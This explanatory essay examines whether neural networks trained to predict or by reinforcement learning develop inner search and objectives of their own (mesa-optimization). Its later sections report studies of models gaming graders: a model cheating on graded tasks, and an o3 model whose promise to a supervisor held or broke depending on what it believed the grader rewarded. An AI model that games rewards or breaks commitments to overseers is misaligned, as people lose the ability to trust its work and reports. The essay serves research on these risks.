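Demski's idea of selection gives the same answers as the 2019 definition. Control depends on how somebody uses the calculation, so any of the five could qualify as control. Even the bidding formula would be part of a controller if a company used it to bid in one auction after another, updating n as rivals joined or left.

The definitions disagree most clearly about the equation solver. It can find the minimum of any quadratic bowl, which the bidding formula can't do, but it compares no candidates and can't recover from a mistake.

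Unrolled Newton steps are harder to classify. In the three-point example, they recover from any change that leaves m between 0 and 1, provided enough steps remain, but a larger change sends m further and further from the answer. They also refine one estimate instead of choosing among several. In the 2022 discussion, the participant who favored the narrow view of search similarly argued that a network that takes five gradient steps in a billion-dimensional space isn't very search-like, because most of the optimization was done by whatever set up its starting point and error signal.

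Tree search meets the 2019 definition because it generates moves and scores the results. Its design determines whether it recovers from a disturbance. A program that scores each branch once may never correct a wrong score, while one that keeps running simulations can average out the error.

### Which properties matter for safety?

One important property is retargetability, Flint's term for whether a very small change could point a system at a different goal. Changing a few values in a robot's memory could make it carry a vase somewhere else, but no such change would make a ball roll to a different spot. The regression networks fit a new line for every prompt, so their objective changes with the data, but only within narrow limits. Nobody has shown that a small change would make one of them compute the worst line instead of the best, let alone optimize for something unrelated to lines.

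A network without search can still pursue the wrong objective. The network that learned to maximize revenue instead of profit could have done so with a formula, by charging half the highest price anyone would pay. It would still have raised its price correctly when demand rose, as a search would.

A network that searched and one that used the formula would choose different prices in less familiar conditions. Suppose demand is 10 − p and ten new customers arrive who will each pay at most 4 for one unit. The network that searched would find that cutting the price from 5 to 4 raises revenue from 25 to 64, while the formula would still give 5. Search therefore makes a wrong objective more dangerous, because the system can pursue it effectively in situations that training didn't cover.

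It also matters whether the objective is about the world. Hubinger and colleagues worry particularly about optimizers whose objectives and procedures carry over to the real world. The sum of squared errors is computed from a few numbers in a prompt, so a network can't reduce it by acquiring money or avoiding shutdown. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* places systems on a spectrum, from language models that reason step by step to a hypothetical AI that simulates large parts of the world and picks the plan that best serves its objective. It predicts that networks will move along this spectrum gradually, using messy combinations of rules of thumb and partial search. If so, there may be no clear point at which a network becomes a mesa-optimizer.

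Finally, an objective inside a network may not govern what the network does. Suppose a predictor forecasts a seller's price by calculating the profit at every possible price and finding the most profitable one. This is a search with an explicit objective, but the objective is part of the predictor's model of the seller. If the seller in the records always charges 10% above the most profitable price, and that price is 6, the predictor will output 6.60. It could satisfy most of the 2019 definition without having a mesa-objective that favors profit, since it uses profit to work out what the seller will do and accuracy to decide what to output.

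## Does predicting optimizers push a network to become one?

A network can forecast a seller's price by searching for the price with the highest profit or by computing (10 + c)/2. If both methods are equally accurate, training for accuracy favors neither. Training therefore pushes the network toward becoming an inner optimizer only to the extent that search lowers the training loss compared with the best method that doesn't search, regardless of how hard the seller worked to find the price.

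### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

The case for strong pressure starts from the fact that a predictor may need abilities the writer never used. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky gives the extreme example of a page that lists a product followed by its prime factors. The writer only had to multiply, but a predictor that can't factor loses about 500 bits. Ordinary text has milder cases. A scientist writes up results after running the experiment, but a predictor has to guess them before seeing them. An author may polish a paragraph for days, while a network gets one forward pass per token. An ideal predictor would also predict the specific mistakes that people make without planning to.

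Even nonsense can be hard to predict. Yudkowsky imagines asking somebody to make up words and hearing a string that ends in "mongo." Saying it takes no skill, but a mind that gave "mongo" a 20% probability in advance, and so had a loss of only 2.3 bits, would need to know the speaker extremely well. Yudkowsky concludes that predicting text is a harder task than being a human, and that networks trained to do it probably won't think as humans do.

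Much of what people write down is the result of somebody's search. According to this argument, every result that a network can't work out adds to its loss, even after the network reaches human ability, so training would keep favoring better ways of finding optima.

A published reply accepts that nothing about text limits a predictor to human intelligence, but denies that this makes the task special. Human brains also predict their sensory input, and that task sets no upper limit on intelligence either. Brains and networks both have limited resources, so what they learn depends on which predictions are worth the effort, and predicting someone's random slips would be about as impractical as predicting lottery numbers.

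One commenter illustrated the point with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees an encrypted copy of the opponent's move before choosing. Winning every time would require breaking the encryption, which could be harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. A program that trains on this game and wins a third of the time has learned nothing remarkable, since random play does as well.

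Later reviewers disagreed about what Yudkowsky had established. One complained that the title describes what GPTs are, while the essay supports only a claim about their training task. Another defended the essay as a claim about the direction in which training pushes a network, since a network at human level could still improve some predictions by becoming more capable. This narrower claim is hard to dispute, but the improvement might not come from search, and it might be tiny compared with what the network could gain by learning something else.

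### Sixty tasks or one formula

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues gave reasons to expect search in particular. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates, so finding the best of 1,001 prices takes about 10 bits. Training can do this work in advance by tuning the network's responses, or the network can do it when it gets a task. For tic-tac-toe, training can do all of it, because a few simple rules give perfect play. But when tasks vary as much as chess positions do, it becomes more useful to leave some of the work to search.

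They turned this into a small model. Suppose there are N tasks, each requiring a completely different policy, and training can supply P bits of optimization in total. Teaching the network to do x bits of search per task costs f(x) of these, and training divides the rest among the tasks. The best amount of search is

x* = argmax (P − f(x))/N + x,

where f(x) can't be more than P. To see how it behaves, take P = 1,000 and f(x) = x². A small increase in x adds the same amount to every task but takes away 2x/N times as much tuning. The two balance when 2x/N = 1, so x* = N/2.

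| Tasks (N) | Search per task (x*) | Tuning per task | Total per task | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 999.75 | 1,000.25 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 5 | 97.5 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 60 | 30 | 1.7 | 31.7 | 16.7 |

With ten tasks, search hardly matters. With 60, it nearly doubles the total. (Above about 63 tasks, learning to search takes all 1,000 bits, and x* stays at 31.6.)

This result depends mostly on the assumption that every task needs its own policy. The 2019 paper has no calculation for the case without that assumption, but the model is easy to extend. Suppose one formula covers all 60 tasks, as (10 + c)/2 covers 60 products with different costs. Tuning the formula for one product then improves the prices of all the others, so training no longer has to be divided among the tasks. The 60 tasks count as one, and x* falls from 30 to 0.5. If the tasks fell into four families with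 a formula for each, x* would be 2. In this extended model, the pressure depends on how many separate rules the data require, which may be far fewer than the number of tasks.

Hubinger and colleagues call their model a toy. Among other things, it assumes that learning to search takes the same effort however many tasks there are. They also suggest applying the idea by training many narrow systems instead of a general one, so that each handles less variety.

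Their argument from compression applies even to a single task. Suppose a network must get through one maze with 100,000 junctions, each offering a left or a right turn. Listing the turns takes 100,000 bits, while a path-finding program of 1,000 characters takes about 8,000. If training favors networks with short descriptions, it may produce one that can solve any maze, even though it saw only one. Compression wouldn't help a network learn random labels, which have no pattern to exploit.

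A text predictor also has to predict people, who often optimize, so a network that predicts them well may have to reason about optimization. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that such a network could probably use the same machinery to do its own optimization.

### Search has to fit in the network

Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, objects mainly to the argument from compression. Search programs have short descriptions partly because description length doesn't count running time. For example, one very short sorting program shuffles a list until it is in order, which takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average for ten items. Programmers often prefer short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's.

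Gradient descent works with a fixed amount of computation. Vendrov's example is a network with at most 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. Evaluating several candidates uses capacity that could improve a single guess. If judging a candidate well takes an eighth of the network, the network can compare at most eight candidates, which is 3 bits of search. In the 2019 model with 60 tasks, a limit of 3 bits reduces the benefit of search from 15 bits per task to just under 3.

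Vendrov allows that a network might well learn to search in randomly generated mazes, where there may be no shortcut to learn instead. The argument also covers only processes that evaluate several candidates and return the best, so a network could still pursue a goal the way a thermostat does. One commenter pointed out that a network could also combine search with learned rules of thumb that make a very short search effective. Leela's look-ahead, which follows a few promising moves within 15 layers, may be something like this.

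The same discussion did not settle whether gradient descent favors short descriptions at all. A commenter argued that it does, indirectly, because more settings of the weights produce simple behaviors than complicated ones, and training from random weights is more likely to end at a behavior that many settings produce. Vendrov replied that gradient descent favors functions with a small norm, a mathematical measure of size, and that these need not have short descriptions.

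Human brains are the usual example of optimizers produced by another optimizer, in this case evolution. But evolution was under more pressure to compress than gradient descent is, because it can change a brain only by changing DNA, which has to specify the brain's structure indirectly. Gradient descent sets each weight directly. Vendrov points out this difference, as do Hubinger and colleagues, and both sources note that future training methods might remove it.

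Hubinger and colleagues also expected limits on running time to discourage inner optimizers, by favoring networks that use rules of thumb worked out during training. They offered a speculative conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. A circuit is a network of simple logical operations. Its size is the number of operations, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of them.

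It may well be false. If the input lists eight profits and the task is to pick the largest, nobody can make the comparisons in advance, so even the smallest circuit has to make them in some form. This is a counterexample only if picking the largest of eight inputs counts as mesa-optimization. Hubinger later argued that if search is the most efficient way to do some task, someone can construct a task whose smallest circuit is deceptive, meaning it behaves well only as a means to another goal. That argument doesn't settle the matter either, and Vendrov doubts its premise for the tasks and networks in use today. Besides, gradient descent doesn't look for the smallest circuit, since developers fix the network's size before training starts.

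Training may not find a search even when one would fit in the network and lower its loss. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and a half-built search may be no better than none. Hubinger and colleagues call this problem reachability, and expect it to be less of a problem for larger, more flexible networks.

### How many bits is a search worth?

The pressure to learn search is roughly the number of bits it saves, compared with the best alternative, multiplied by how often it saves them. Suppose a list of large primes appears once in 10^12 tokens and adds 500 bits to the loss of a predictor that can't factor. Learning to factor would then lower the average loss by 5 × 10^−10 bits per token. A rule of grammar that saves a hundredth of a bit on one token in a hundred would lower it by 200,000 times as much.

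The frequencies in this table are guesses, chosen to show how the estimate works:

| What the network learns | Bits saved each time | How often | Bits saved per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| To factor large products | 500 | 1 in 10^12 | 5 × 10^−10 |
| To search in one specialized field | 1 | 1 in 10^8 | 10^−8 |
| To search in 10,000 such fields | 1 | 1 in 10^4 | 10^−4 |
| A rule of grammar | 0.01 | 1 in 100 | 10^−4 |

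A network would have a vast number of more useful things to learn than a search procedure for a single field. A procedure that worked in 10,000 fields would be as valuable as a rule of grammar. The case for strong pressure therefore depends on whether the same machinery can search for proofs, prices and chess moves, or each subject needs its own way of generating and judging candidates. If a formula predicts the answer as well as a search does, as with bids in a symmetric auction, learning to search doesn't improve the predictions, however often such problems come up.

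There is some evidence that networks learn roughly in this order. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) studies small networks that learn several regression tasks at once. It proves that the best network with room for N features keeps the N with the highest "utility," which is a task's frequency multiplied by how much the feature contributes to it. Suppose a common task makes up 90% of the data and has three features that contribute 1, 0.5 and 0.1, while a rare task makes up the other 10% and has one feature that contributes 1. The utilities are 0.9, 0.45 and 0.09 for the common task and 0.1 for the rare one. A network with room for two features learns nothing about the rare task, although it could represent that task. A network with room for three learns the rare task's feature instead of the common task's third.

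The researchers found the same pattern in language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They mixed new tasks into ordinary text at different frequencies, and only the larger models learned the rare, complex ones. Small models briefly learned a rare task, then lost it as updates from more common material overwrote it. Larger models had already learned the common material well, so its updates were weaker.

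This suggests that pressure too weak to affect one network could affect a larger one, but it doesn't make a network likely to learn factoring from text. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills that small ones miss* reports that the models saw at most 210 billion tokens, so something that occurs once in 10^12 tokens probably wouldn't have appeared at all. The new tasks, comparing numbers and adding with remainders, were also simple. A complicated search might have to be considerably more useful than those tasks for gradient descent to assemble it.

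### A solver, a model of someone else, or a goal

Suppose the pressure is strong enough, and a network trained on sales records does learn to search. The search could have any of three roles:

- A solver that helps with prediction. The network might fit a demand curve to earlier sales by finding the curve with the smallest error, then use it to forecast the next price.
- A model of someone else's optimization. The network might work out which price would give the seller the most profit, because the seller is probably trying to do the same.
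- An objective of the network's own. The network might choose its outputs for what they bring about, such as higher profits.

The worry that Hubinger and colleagues described applies only to networks with their own objectives. The question is whether networks that act as solvers or model other people tend to develop such objectives.

Training a network only to predict often discourages it from becoming an optimizer. If a seller always charges 10% too much, a network that outputs the most profitable price has a higher loss than one that models the seller's habit. The same applies to bidders who bid too much and chess players who miss a checkmate. To predict people well, a network has to account for their objectives without adopting those objectives itself.

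Hubinger and colleagues give one reason to expect a network that predicts optimizers to become one anyway. To predict what people will do, a network might have to reason much as they do, and have motives of its own for preferring one choice to another. In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter objected that this fails to distinguish a network that consults a simulation of human judgment for information from one that itself becomes a humanlike reasoner with humanlike goals. Another participant thought the second possibility was intended, and considered the argument plausible for tasks such as writing fiction but still quite speculative.

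A related objection was that a network using optimization machinery to predict others contains an optimizer but isn't one itself. The reply was that the network learned all of this machinery, so it could use what it learned for prediction to make its own plans, or use what it learned for planning to make predictions.

Reuse is possible, but something has to favor it. If a network's only task is to predict a seller, planning how to raise the seller's profits doesn't improve its predictions. The extra connections would take up capacity, and when they changed a forecast they would usually make it worse. However, a network with a goal of its own might predict accurately as a means to that goal, and its loss could then be as low as an ordinary predictor's. Training on accuracy couldn't distinguish the two, but it also gives no particular reason to expect the one with a goal.

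A network that predicts what an optimizer would do can affect the world without becoming an optimizer itself. Suppose a company asks a language model what a ruthless seller would charge, and then charges that price. The ruthless seller's objective then determines the company's actual prices, even though the network only predicted what such a seller would say.

One response to Yudkowsky's essay distinguishes between a model thinking *in order to* predict what a person would write and a model thinking *by* predicting it. To find out how a news story ends, for example, a model could forecast the ending directly, or it could predict the step-by-step reasoning of someone trying to work it out. If the predicted reasoning gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from repeating steps that people found useful. Those steps often serve a person's goal, so a model that reproduces them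 also reproduces some of the pursuit of that goal.

### When reward follows prediction

Developers now use models in ways that weaken two of the arguments against inner search. Models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so they can propose an idea, test it and try another over thousands of forward passes instead of fitting the whole search into one. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected that being able to store intermediate results would favor mesa-optimizers, because it gives a network more time to compute. But a search in written reasoning also leaves a record that people can partly read.

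Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Under this training, a model that plans to achieve a result can score higher than one that predicts what a typical person would do. Planning machinery that helped only with prediction in the first stage of training can therefore become useful for choosing actions. By 2024, one reviewer of Yudkowsky's essay had already described the question about models trained only to predict human text as academic.

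This training is also very varied. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes the AI labs' main bet as training models on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments, in the hope that the models learn general problem-solving skills. This variety corresponds to a large N in the 2019 model.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explore how training in varied environments might affect what a network learns. The network could learn separate skills for each environment, or it could learn to reason about what the grader will reward. What it learns about pleasing a grader in one environment may help in the next. If so, adding environments strengthens this general habit, which can become dominant even if it was rare at first. Variety should also strengthen harmless general skills, such as arithmetic. The result assumes that reasoning about reward gives an advantage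 on average and transfers between environments at least as well as the separate skills do. A commenter objected that the toy model includes no penalty for learning more skills. If reasoning about the grader works only when the network also has the local skill, learning both may not be worthwhile.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at several organizations, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Arguments about these pressures have mostly been qualitative, and measurements would give researchers a shared way to test them.

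Selection of this kind can spread a trait only if some outputs already show it. Suppose 10% of a model's outputs show some trait and earn an average reward of 0.8, while the rest earn 0.5. If outputs multiplied in proportion to their reward, as organisms do in proportion to fitness, the trait's share would rise to 15% after one round. If no outputs showed the trait, its share would stay at zero. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) confirms this for a trait linked to reward in a small, fully calculable system. Learning to predict text may therefore matter, because people's writing is full of plans, ambitions and attempts to please examiners, and a model that can reproduce them starts reinforcement learning with those traits available.

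Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested a version of this claim. They made two copies of OpenAI's o3 at each of several points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They used invented documents to teach one copy that its grader liked one style of code and its developers another, and to teach the other copy the reverse. If a model follows its grader, the two copies should write different code.

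The difference between the copies tended to grow over the run, while the model's response to other authorities changed much less. The same happened with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. Late in the run, whether it kept its promise depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded. These tests measure how beliefs about the grader affect behavior, but not whether the model searches for ways to please the grader or follows a learned habit.

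The effect may not be universal. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. The model in the original experiment was trained differently, so both results could be right.

Another experiment suggests that such habits can have limits. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find, many of which could reward cheating. The model cheated on many other graded tasks. On safety tests that didn't involve hacking or grading, it behaved no worse than the regular model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to do harmful things by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader visible. The model may have learned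 a habit that applies only to graded tasks, or it may consistently pursue good grades, which wouldn't affect its behavior when there was no grade to earn.
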